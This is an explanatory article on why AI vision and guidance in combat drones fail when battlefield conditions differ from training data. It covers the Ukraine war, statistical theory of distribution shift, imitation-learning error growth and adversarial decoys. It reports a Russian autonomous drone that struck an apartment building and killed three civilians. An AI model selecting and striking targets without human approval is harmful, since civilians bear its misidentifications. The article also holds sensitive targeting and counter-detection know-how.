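# Distribution shift and brittleness in AI-enabled combat drones

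## What an AI-enabled drone learns from data and what changes in combat

An AI-enabled drone is an uncrewed aircraft that uses a trained model for part of its perception, navigation or steering. Developers train the model on recorded examples, mostly images, but the drone may fly in conditions missing from those recordings, such as a different season, a new camera or a vehicle under netting. Distribution shift is the difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change that looks small or that a person could handle.

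Much of what is publicly known about these drones in combat comes from the war in Ukraine. Both sides have worked on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), and Russia began using it in 2023 on the Lancet-3, a drone that dives into its target. Both armies wanted machine vision because of electronic warfare, the jamming or falsifying of radio and satellite signals. A pilot steers an FPV (first-person-view) drone by watching its live video, and a jammer that breaks the radio link usually ends the attack unless software can finish the flight alone.

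### One assisted strike

A common strike drone is a quadcopter with 7- to 10-inch propellers, an explosive charge and an add-on module. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study based on dozens of interviews, describes these modules as usually smaller than a bar of soap, with a chip, embedded software and sometimes a camera.

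The pilot flies towards the front, searches the video, finds a vehicle and decides whether it is a target. Some modules help with the search. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that CSIS examined, contains a detector, a model that marks objects in an image and names their class. Its developers trained it on open-source data to mark infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air-defence systems and armoured vehicles. Simpler modules don't run a trained model at this stage.

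Next the pilot selects the object on the screen, and software called a tracker follows it from frame to frame. The object can be a soldier, a bunker or a missile launcher, because the simplest trackers don't need to identify what they follow. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the function to the predictive focus that decent digital cameras have had for years.

When the link fails, the pilot loses the video feed and can no longer correct the aim or call off the attack. Jamming does not affect the tracker's images, because the module's camera is on board the drone.

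Onboard software steers the drone the rest of the way, which engineers call terminal or last-mile guidance. The tracker locates the target in the picture, and a guidance rule turns that position into steering commands. Engineers can write this rule by hand. A classical one, proportional navigation, turns the drone at a constant multiple, often between 3 and 5, of the rate at which the line of sight to the target rotates. If the line of sight stops rotating while the distance shrinks, the drone and target are on a collision course. An autopilot then converts the commands into motor speeds; ZIR uses ArduPilot, an open-source program, for its autonomous flight. The only learned part of such a strike can therefore be a detector that the pilot consults before clicking, and the simplest modules have no learned part.

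### Image lock, detector, visual navigation and flight policy

A simple image lock stores the patch of pixels around the pilot's click and looks for the most similar patch in the next frame. It has no training data, so strictly speaking it isn't subject to distribution shift. It still fails when the target's appearance changes during the flight. If a vehicle drives into shadow or behind a treeline, the stored patch no longer matches, and the lock may move to the background or another object.

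A detector keeps working through many such changes because its training pictures showed vehicles in shadow, from the side and partly hidden. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, told the Kyiv Independent that recognising the target itself, rather than a set of pixels, was among the biggest changes in its software. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes such software as comparing camera images with previously uploaded examples, without an operator's understanding of the situation. (A neural network stores numerical weights fitted to the examples, not the examples themselves.) If the examples lacked snow or vehicles in welded cages, the detector may miss or misidentify the object, and it can do so in every frame.

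Visual navigation estimates the drone's position from camera images when satellite signals are jammed. An error in this estimate can bring the drone to the wrong place even if its detector works. One method measures how the ground moves between frames and adds up the motion, so small errors accumulate with distance. The other matches the ground below to stored imagery, which fails where the imagery is out of date or where fields and snow offer nothing distinctive. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that its motion-based system at first worked only below 30 metres because images from higher up had too few usable features. Better geometric methods and a large stock of the company's own flight data raised the limit to 300 metres.

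A flight policy is a rule, here a trained network, that turns what the drone senses directly into control commands. It replaces hand-written guidance and control, and developers usually train it in a simulator. It typically fails when a heavier warhead, a worn propeller or a gust outside the simulated range changes how the aircraft responds, because its commands still suit the responses it learned in training. Such policies are used mainly in research, while ZIR's combination of trained vision with a conventional autopilot is closer to what armies have bought.

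### The limits of the onboard computer

Terminal guidance matters most when the link is dead, and the drone then cannot use a data centre's computing power. Everything has to run on a board that the drone can lift and that its owner can afford to lose in each strike. The Fourth Law's vision modules cost roughly $70 when the Kyiv Independent wrote about them. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, written in October 2026, gives the price of the firm's TFL-1 module, which includes a camera, as $150 and up, or 10 to 20 percent on top of the cost of a drone. The Nvidia Jetson Orin, a more capable minicomputer that investigators keep finding in Russian weapons, starts at $249 without a camera. The board also draws power from the flight battery, and its weight reduces the payload the drone can carry.

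Image resolution limits the range at which recognition can work. At 500 metres, a camera with a 90-degree field of view captures a scene 1,000 metres wide. If the picture is 640 pixels wide, a six-metre vehicle covers about four pixels at that distance and about 19 at 100 metres. Doubling the resolution in both directions doubles those figures and quadruples the number of pixels to process. A narrower lens also helps, but it takes away the wide view that a pilot needs for flying. This arithmetic partly explains why sources disagree about recognition range. A Ukrainian developer, cited by the Institute for the Study of War, said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, whereas CSIS gives an average range of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. The two claims may refer to different cameras, and the longer figures come from a study that relied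 heavily on interviews with manufacturers and officials.

Delay causes a similar problem. Video at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. ZIR's makers claim it can handle targets moving at up to 64 km/h, with a precision of about 90 centimetres. If the whole chain from camera to motor takes 100 milliseconds, a vehicle at that speed moves 1.8 metres before the drone responds. The software therefore has to predict where the target will be, and the prediction goes wrong when the driver brakes.

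Ukrainian developers respond by training small models on small, specific datasets. These models run fast on cheap chips, and a team can retrain them quickly. CSIS reports that several specialised models analysed drone footage much more accurately than one comprehensive model. But a model fitted to one camera, altitude and season may do worse in other conditions, because its training data included fewer examples of them. Much of Ukraine's stock of training footage also comes from cheap analog cameras. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told the Kyiv Independent that a model trained on this footage can distinguish a tank from a person, but that nobody had worked out how to distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

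### Three forms of distribution shift

Each image x has a correct label y, such as "tank" or "decoy". The joint probability distribution of images and labels, P(x, y), is different in combat from what it was in the training data. Statisticians classify this difference by which part of the distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the correct label for any given image, P(y | x), stays the same. A tank in snow should still be labelled a tank, but the detector may have seen few white backgrounds in training. A new camera with different colours and noise has the same effect. The Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry that builds image-recognition models, faced several such changes at once in 2022. According to CSIS, the team had trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads. When Russian forces withdrew from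 northern Ukraine, vehicles stopped moving freely past those cameras, so the team had to turn to drone footage with different angles, resolutions and object sizes, and the old models became less useful.

Label shift occurs when the frequency of each kind of object, P(y), changes but the appearance of each kind, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose the training footage held twice as many vehicles as decoys, and the enemy then sets out inflatable tanks until decoys outnumber vehicles four to one. Many more of the detector's reports will be wrong, even though vehicles and decoys look the same as they did in training.

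In concept shift, the probability that an image x has the label y, written P(y | x), changes. For example, when an army captures an enemy tank and uses it in battle, an image that used to mean "enemy" now means "friend". A detector that labels the vehicle "tank" is still right, although the pilot has to know whose tank it is. A detector that labels it "enemy tank" is wrong, and training on more pictures of the same kind of tank will not fix the error, because the tank's appearance no longer shows which side is using it. Repainted markings would partly restore that information, if the camera can resolve them.

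Real changes mix these forms. Winter whitens the ground and also alters which vehicles move, and when.

Changes in combat also differ in whether someone made them to defeat the model. Snow falls regardless of what a detector handles badly, so a developer can collect winter footage and estimate how much accuracy the detector loses on average. An enemy looks for weaknesses and repeats whatever works, so an average over past images cannot predict how the detector will perform against that enemy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The distinction is not always clear, because a net that a tank crew hangs to physically stop a drone also changes the tank's appearance, whether or not the crew had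 a detector in mind.

### Counting hits and misses

Tests of detectors report a few standard scores. In an invented example of how label shift affects these scores, a detector with fixed settings marks 80 percent of real vehicles and 20 percent of decoys as vehicles.

| | Test footage | At the front |
|---|---|---|
| Real vehicles present | 20 | 10 |
| Decoys present | 10 | 40 |
| Real vehicles reported | 16 | 8 |
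| Decoys reported as vehicles | 2 | 8 |
| Recall | 16 of 20 = 80% | 8 of 10 = 80% |
| Precision | 16 of 18 = 89% | 8 of 16 = 50% |

Recall is the share of real targets that the detector reports, and precision is the share of reported targets that are real. Here precision falls sharply while recall holds steady, even though neither the model nor the appearance of any object has changed. A developer who published only recall would miss the drop in precision.

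A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If the detector's reports had an average confidence of 0.89 on the test footage, it was well calibrated there, because about 89% of them were correct. At the front, its average confidence is still 0.89, but only half of its reports are correct. A drone with a rule such as "attack above 0.85" could therefore act on reports that are much less reliable than their confidence scores suggest.

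A detector reports an object only when its confidence passes an adjustable threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector might report 19 of the 20 vehicles in the test footage but also 7 decoys, for a recall of 95 percent and a precision of 73 percent. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve is the average precision for one class of object. The mean over all classes is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one enough, commonly when the shared area is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. mAP is convenient for ranking detectors, but it is a poor guide to how a drone will perform in a strike. It combines results from all thresholds, while a drone flies with only one. A good score on trucks can also hide a bad one on ambulances, and mAP does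 not measure tracking or steering.

### How much autonomy drones have now

Full autonomy, in which a drone searches, selects and strikes alone, remains rare as of October 2026. Assisted strikes are the usual arrangement, and the Hindustan Times reports that both armies now use them routinely. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention, so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target.

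AI-assisted strikes have increased quickly. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. In September 2026 its defence ministry said that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. The announcement, as carried in Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, gives no starting number. The ministry had just tested guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting at least twice in three attempts. This test is easier than it sounds, since a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing.

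Some Russian drones reportedly select targets and strike without an operator's approval. Russia has used the V2U, an attack drone, in combat since February 2025, and Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin inside one. Tom's Hardware describes months of trials in which the V2U selected its own targets. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist described a drone that, judging by its equipment, was probably the V2U, though the Institute for the Study of War, which relays the account, does not name the type. The drone reportedly navigated by terrain, classified and selected targets, and needed no operator's approval to strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. By comparison, CSIS's annual figure for 2024 implies that Ukraine alone was building about 4,000 FPV drones a day.

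The best-documented case is a strike on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, which the New York Times investigated. Operators sent about six Molniya drones, cheap fixed-wing aircraft without antennas for a control link, towards a petrol station. Onboard software was meant to choose the exact aim point, most likely propane tanks. One drone hit an apartment building on the way and killed three civilians. Investigators could read the terrain images and the list of target classes because the computer was unencrypted. The account relies mainly on Ukrainian officials and experts. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the newspaper photographed modules from two other wrecks and did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians.

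Ukraine has run similar tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told the Times that the country had tried a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

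## Theory: why accuracy falls when conditions differ from the training data

Developers usually test a detector on images picked at random from their footage and kept out of training. If it mislabels 30 of 1,000 such images, its error rate on further images from the same source is very probably between 2 and 4 percent. The estimate works because the test images differ from the others only by chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test as a contract about a model's average performance on future data from the training distribution. The estimate therefore doesn't cover images from a different season or front. Theory can also limit the error on those images, but only with further assumptions.

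### A limit on the error in new conditions

The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to models that sort inputs into two classes, such as "vehicle" and "no vehicle", when the developer has plenty of labelled data from the old conditions and little or none from the new ones. For every model in a given family:

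error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + ½ × distance + λ

An ordinary test estimates the error in the old conditions. The distance measures how much the disagreement between two models in the family can change from summer images to winter images. Each pair of models has a rate of disagreement on each set of images, and the distance is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 2.

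A developer can estimate the distance without labels by training classifiers to tell summer images from winter ones. Each classifier is built from the disagreements between two models. If the best classifier misclassifies 10 percent of the images from each season, the distance is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. If it does no better than guessing, the two error rates add up to 1 and the distance is zero.

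The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of summer and winter errors that any single model in the family can achieve. As *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out, λ is zero if the same labelling rule holds in both conditions and the family of models contains that rule.

The proof compares the detector with the best single model, h*. Whenever the detector is wrong in winter, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the detector's winter error is at most h*'s winter error plus their winter disagreement rate. By the definition of the distance, that rate exceeds their summer disagreement rate by at most half the distance. Whenever they disagree in summer, one of them is wrong, so their summer disagreement rate is at most the sum of their summer errors. The detector's winter error is therefore at most its summer error plus half the distance plus λ, the sum of h*'s summer and winter errors.

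### Why the bound does not predict the loss

With a summer error of 3 percent, a distance of 1.6 and a λ of 4 percent, the bound is 0.03 + 0.8 + 0.04, or 87 percent. The detector's real winter error could still be 5 percent. Snow makes winter images easy to distinguish from summer ones, which increases the distance, but it doesn't make a detector that ignores the ground less accurate. The distance depends on the pair of models that snow affects most, and the detector on the drone may resemble neither.

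Working from a finite number of images adds another term to the bound. This term grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. For a family with a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled images from each season, the extra term in the formula of Ben-David and colleagues is about 21. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is then uninformative. This can easily happen with large neural networks, for which the theorem is more useful for identifying what affects the error than for calculating a limit on it.

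The term λ is difficult for a different reason. Estimating it usually takes at least some labelled data from the new conditions, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. Suppose an army captures every enemy tank of one type, so that the correct label for that type changes from enemy to friendly. This is concept shift. If the type makes up 20 percent of the images before and after, the distance is zero, yet a detector that labelled every old image correctly now mislabels 20 percent. Any single model must get those tanks wrong in one of the two periods, so λ is 20 percent and the bound is exact. A developer who has only unlabelled new footage sees a perfect test score and a distance of zero, so neither figure warns of the errors.

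Training on some labeled data from the new conditions reduces the effect of both terms. If a developer gives the new data a weight α and the old data a weight 1 − α, the weighted error differs from the error in the new conditions by at most (1 − α) × (½ × distance + λ). A weight of one half therefore halves the maximum gap. When the new labels are few, however, a very high weight makes the model fit random variation in the small sample. Ben-David and colleagues derive the best weight from the distance and the sizes of the two datasets.

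### Precision when decoys outnumber vehicles

The bound limits the overall error rate, which can fall even as label shift lowers precision. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 90 percent of real vehicles and mistakes 5 percent of decoys for vehicles. In a test with 1,000 of each, it reports 900 vehicles and 50 decoys, for a precision of about 95 percent. At the front, where only one object in twenty is a real vehicle, 2,000 objects would include 100 vehicles and 1,900 decoys. The detector would report 90 of the vehicles and 95 of the decoys, for a precision of about 49 percent.

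Meanwhile, the detector's error rate has fallen. In the test, it missed 100 vehicles and reported 50 decoys as vehicles, for 150 mistakes in 2,000 objects, or 7.5 percent. At the front it makes 105 mistakes, or about 5 percent, because most objects are now decoys and it usually classifies decoys correctly. A commander who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the detector had improved.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. A real vehicle is 18 times as likely as a decoy to trigger a report (90 percent against 5 percent), so each report multiplies the odds that the object is real by 18. Odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become 18 to 19. To regain 95 percent precision at the front without missing more vehicles, the detector would have to report only about 0.26 percent of decoys. A developer who knows the new proportion can at least correct the confidence scores with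 this arithmetic, if vehicles and decoys still look as they did in training. In combat, however, the enemy chooses the number of decoys and can change it overnight.

### Reweighting old data

Under covariate shift, where only the mix of images changes, a developer can weight old footage to resemble the new conditions. Each image x gets the weight P_new(x) / P_old(x), so images that have become more common count for more. The weighted average error on the old footage then equals the expected error in the new conditions.

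If snow appears in 2 percent of 10,000 old images but 60 percent of this winter's flights cross snow, each of the 200 snow images gets a weight of 30 and each of the others about 0.4. The weighted average reflects the right share of snow, but it is unreliable because 200 images carry 60 percent of the total weight. By a standard formula for weighted samples, it is only about as precise as an average over 550 equally weighted images.

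If the old footage contains no snow, P_old(x) is zero for every snow image, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and there are no snow images to apply it to. The weighting requires that anything that can occur in the new conditions had some chance of occurring in the old ones, a condition statisticians call positivity or overlap. A vehicle in a type of welded cage that nobody had built when the footage was recorded violates this condition. A model may still recognise the vehicle, depending on which features it learned to use, but the weighted average contains no evidence about whether it will.

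### Shortcuts

Models often learn features that nobody intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. To illustrate this, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position.

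A rule based on shape would have worked on the first set of new pictures, and so would a rule that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All of these rules get the same score on any test that keeps the original layout. A random split of the training footage keeps that layout by design, however many images the developer sets aside.

Geirhos and colleagues describe higher-stakes cases. One classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Other networks failed to recognise cows on a beach after training on pictures that usually showed cows on grass. In an old story, often called the tank legend, a network meant to detect tanks learned to recognise the weather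 in the photographs instead. The story may not be true, but it illustrates the same mechanism.

A detector could learn similar shortcuts from drone footage. Pilots aim at the target, so recordings of attacks tend to show the vehicle near the centre of the picture, and most vehicles in them may stand on roads or at the end of fresh tracks. A detector that relied on tracks would miss a tank parked in a barn, and could report a plywood decoy as a vehicle if a truck had left tracks leading up to it. More footage of the same kind wouldn't help, since it would repeat the same association, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts. A network's design can prevent it from learning some of these shortcuts. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, could not have learned the rule about where stars and moons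 appear. Geirhos and colleagues don't estimate how often aerial detectors rely on shortcuts. Measuring this requires tests that deliberately break the association between the shortcut and the target.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Training the same model twice can produce models that rely on different shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They repeatedly trained models with the same data and design, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights, among other things. The resulting models scored nearly the same on the ordinary test. The researchers then gave them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour, such as coping with noise or a different camera.

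D'Amour and colleagues found that the copies' scores on the stress tests diverged in every application they examined, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. This spread matters because if misleading data alone had caused the failures, all copies should have failed in roughly the same way.

Suppose a detector receives one score for a vehicle's outline and another for track marks. In the training footage, both scores equal 1 for every vehicle and 0 for everything else. The detector computes w × outline + (1 − w) × tracks and reports a vehicle when the sum exceeds 0.5, so every w between 0 and 1 fits the training data perfectly. On frozen ground a vehicle leaves no tracks, and its sum is just w. A detector with w = 0.8 still reports the vehicle but one with w = 0.3 misses it, even though the two performed identically on the training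 and test images.

Teams that retrain their models often, as Ukrainian developers do, produce a different model each time. A field trial of one version is therefore weaker evidence about the next than it appears, even if the new version has the same design and an equal or better test score. D'Amour and colleagues propose testing every model directly for the behaviour it needs, and report that forcing a model to behave this way need not lower its ordinary test score. Such stress tests are still hard to write for changes that nobody has thought of.

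### Confidence under shift

A drone could avoid some of these failures if its detector became less confident on unfamiliar images, but often it doesn't. A typical classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. These depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between classes, not directly on whether the training data contained anything similar. With two classes, a score difference of 2 becomes a confidence of 88 percent. If an unfamiliar camera exaggerates a feature the classifier uses and doubles the difference to 4, the confidence rises to 98 percent, even though the training data contained fewer such images.

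*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared several ways of estimating confidence, partly on images corrupted with increasing severity. Both accuracy and calibration generally got worse as the corruption grew. Adjusting the confidence scores on held-out data from the old conditions gave good calibration in those conditions, but the benefit faded under shift. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best under shift. This is hard to do on a cheap onboard computer, since five networks take about five times the computation of one. The practical risk is a model that remains confident when it is often wrong, like the one in a US Air Force test that was confident but right only about 25 percent of the time.

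A separate check could flag unfamiliar images before the drone acts on them. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) reports tests of three networks trained to classify scenes in aerial images, such as coasts. Accuracy fell from 97–99 percent on held-out images from the training dataset to 84–93 percent on two datasets collected by other teams.

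They then tried to pick out the shifted images one at a time. For the network with the largest drop, from 98 to 84 percent, they used its highest class probability as the warning signal. Given one familiar and one shifted image, this signal ranked them correctly about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At the threshold with a true-positive rate of 95 percent, the false-positive rate was 83 percent. More elaborate methods did about as well, and the best reached 77 percent.

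Statistical tests on groups of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the shift better as the groups grew. At 30 frames a second, collecting 64 frames takes about two seconds, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers more than 40 metres in that time. Consecutive frames also show nearly the same scene, so they contain less information than 64 separate images. The study used whole scenes and a data-centre graphics card, so its figures don't transfer directly to small vehicles and drone boards. The figures also don't measure calibration, since the networks still classified most of the shifted images correctly.

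### How errors build up during a flight

A flight policy partly creates its own distribution shift. When it turns the drone slightly the wrong way, the next image comes from a position that the drone would not otherwise have reached. This matters most for imitation learning, in which developers train a policy to copy the commands in recorded flights. Because the recorded pilot is skilled, the recordings include few of the bad positions that the policy reaches.

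Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on the total error grows with the square of the flight's length. Suppose a flight has T steps, and the policy chooses a wrong command with an average probability of ε per step on the pilot's own flights. Each wrong step adds at most 1 to the total error. Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same states as the pilot would be, so the chance that this mistake comes at step t is at most the policy's error rate at that step on the pilot's flights. After the mistake, the drone may be in states missing from the recordings, where nothing limits the error rate. In the worst case every remaining step is wrong, so the first mistake and the steps after it add at most T to the total. The expected total error is therefore at most T times the sum of the error rates at all steps. Those rates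 average ε, so their sum is Tε and the bound is T²ε.

With an average error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, a policy would be expected to get 0.1 steps wrong per flight if each mistake affected only its own step. The bound is 10 wrong steps per flight. A policy reaches it if all its initial mistakes fall on the first step and it never recovers, so that one flight in ten has all 100 steps wrong and the other nine have none. If the initial mistakes are spread evenly over the flight, the limit is about 5.

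*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that quadratic growth occurs in some problems and shows when it doesn't. If an expert who took over after a mistake would lose at most u steps getting back on course, the total loss over T steps is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate per step. For a fixed u, this limit grows only linearly with T. The difference is large in long flights, as the figures for ε = 0.001 and u = 5 show.

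| Steps in the flight | A mistake costs one step (Tε) | A mistake costs at most five (5Tε) | No recovery (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1 | 40 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 90 |

At 30 commands a second, 300 steps last ten seconds.

The better guarantee holds only if ε is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues obtain such states with a procedure called DAgger. The policy runs, an expert supplies the right command for each state it visited, and the developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. Developers can do the same for drones in simulated flights. This is much harder in combat, because a strike drone destroys itself and a jammed one may send back no record of where it went wrong.

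Recent theory is less favourable to flight control. The 2010 result counts each command as right or wrong, which suits a choice between "left" and "right". But motor commands are continuous, and a network almost never matches the pilot's value exactly, so nearly every step counts as wrong and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the deviation instead. They constructed problems in which it grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away on their own. For example, a deviation of one millimetre that grows by 10 percent a step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

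The proof uses two systems that the recordings don't contain enough data to tell apart. Each system has an expert whose commands keep it stable but would destabilise the other. A policy that closely copies the recorded commands will therefore destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary imitation produced larger errors than sending random commands or none at all.

The exponential result for stable systems applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state and add at most a fixed kind of random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues show that more complicated policies can avoid exponential growth in error, and that ordinary imitation also works if the recorded flights cover a wide enough range of states. In some problems with unstable systems, no method that learns from a fixed set of recordings avoids this growth. A quadcopter without stabilising software is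 unstable, so it matters in theory as well as in practice whether a network drives the motors or gives commands to a conventional autopilot.

Action chunking, one of the more complicated designs, has a policy plan several commands at once and execute them without using new data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes the result of Simchowitz and colleagues as evidence that changing the learning procedure alone is not enough, and studies chunking and different ways of collecting data. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) quantifies the benefit. Over H steps, errors can grow as 2^H for an ordinary policy, and as (k + 1)^(H/k) for one that fits the expert well over chunks of k commands. With 100 steps and chunks of ten, the growth factor drops from about 10^30 to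 about 26 billion, which is still too large to give a useful guarantee. The paper also finds that a policy acting on delayed observations gets the same reduction, so the benefit doesn't come from chunking itself.

Both methods have drawbacks for a drone chasing a vehicle. At 30 commands a second, ten commands take a third of a second, and a vehicle travelling at 64 km/h covers about six metres in that time. The analysis also assumes smooth dynamics without randomness, and gusts or a damaged propeller would violate that assumption.

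These are worst cases, and imitation often works. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that methods using recorded human demonstrations have solved tasks on which the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison failed. It treats the coverage of the demonstrations as decisive, because a policy that copies commands with low error can still fail when it controls the robot. Few combat drones fly on a fully learned policy so far. But a trained detector that feeds a hand-written guidance rule can cause a similar spiral of errors if one false detection turns the camera away from the target.

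### An enemy who reacts to the model

Worst-case error is the right measure of a detector when an enemy is looking for its weaknesses. To calculate it, an evaluator finds the largest error the enemy can cause on each vehicle by changing its appearance within some set of permitted changes, then averages these errors over all the vehicles.

Suppose tank crews have ten possible disguises, and each hides a different 5 percent of vehicles from the detector. If crews pick a disguise at random, the detector misses 5 percent of vehicles. If each crew finds one that works for its vehicle whenever there is one, the detector misses 50 percent, even though no disguise has become more effective. An ordinary test would still show a 5 percent miss rate. Similarly, Go programs far stronger than any human have lost to opponents who searched for their weaknesses.

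How close an enemy comes to the worst case depends on what it knows about the model. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) sorts attackers by their access. A white-box attacker has the network's design and weights, and can calculate which change would fool it. A grey-box attacker trains a substitute network and hopes that whatever fools the substitute also fools the original. A black-box attacker can only try inputs and watch the results. A crew that notices which of its vehicles get hit is roughly a black-box attacker. An army that recovers an intact, unencrypted module from a wreck, as Ukrainian investigators did in July 2026, may come close to white-box access.

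Guarantees against such attackers usually cover only small changes to the pixels. A developer can sometimes prove that no change within a preset limit will alter the output. A camouflage net or a plywood shell over a tank changes far more pixels than these proofs cover, and nobody can list in advance everything a crew might attach to a vehicle.

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues holds for any model and any pair of distributions, so it remains true against an enemy who reacts. But the developer's estimate of the distance between the distributions becomes unreliable, because it is based on last week's images and the enemy may choose how to appear next week after seeing which model is in use.

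*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) develops a theory for cases in which deploying a model changes the data it encounters. D(θ) is the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and the model is judged by its error on D(θ). A model is stable if retraining it on D(θ) would return the same model. Perdomo and colleagues asked whether repeatedly retraining on the latest data leads to a stable model.

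Repeated retraining settles at a stable point if sβ/γ is below 1. Here s is the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model, β is the limit on how fast the slope of the loss function, which measures the model's errors, can change, and γ is that function's minimum curvature. Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most sβ/γ. At a ratio of 0.5, at most about 3 percent of the distance is left after five rounds. If the enemy responds strongly enough to push the ratio above 1, retraining may never settle.

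Suppose a detector can look for either a vehicle's outline or its engine heat, and the crew can mask only one of them at a time. The detector finds 90 percent of vehicles when its cue is visible and 20 percent when it is masked. If crews mask their outlines, the developer switches to heat and the rate returns to 90 percent, until crews mask heat instead and it drops to 20 percent again. A fleet that carries each detector on half of its drones finds 55 percent whichever cue crews mask. That is worse than a single detector does right after a switch, but much better than it does once crews have adapted.

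Most of the conditions for convergence are hard to meet in combat. The theorem requires a loss function with a single lowest point, which deep networks generally lack, and a response that depends only on the current model. Real crews respond late, remember what worked against earlier models and may save a new disguise for an important operation. Even at a stable point, a detector may perform poorly. In the game with two cues, once the enemy also splits its masking evenly, neither side gains by changing, but the detectors still miss 45 percent of the vehicles.

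## Controlled tests of target recognition under new conditions

Researchers measure how much a distribution shift degrades a model's performance by training it on data from one set of conditions, then comparing its results on held-out data from those conditions with its results on labelled data from others. Military researchers were doing this with radar images in the 1990s. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded MSTAR, a programme that recorded vehicles with airborne radar. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes the public MSTAR dataset as showing ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 troop carrier, from all sides at a resolution of one foot.

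MSTAR tests use either standard or extended operating conditions. Under standard conditions, the test images show vehicles with the same serial numbers and equipment as the training images, from somewhat different angles. Extended conditions involve a larger change, such as a much steeper view, a turned turret or another version of the vehicle. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) also includes tests with radar noise, a new scene and partly hidden vehicles.

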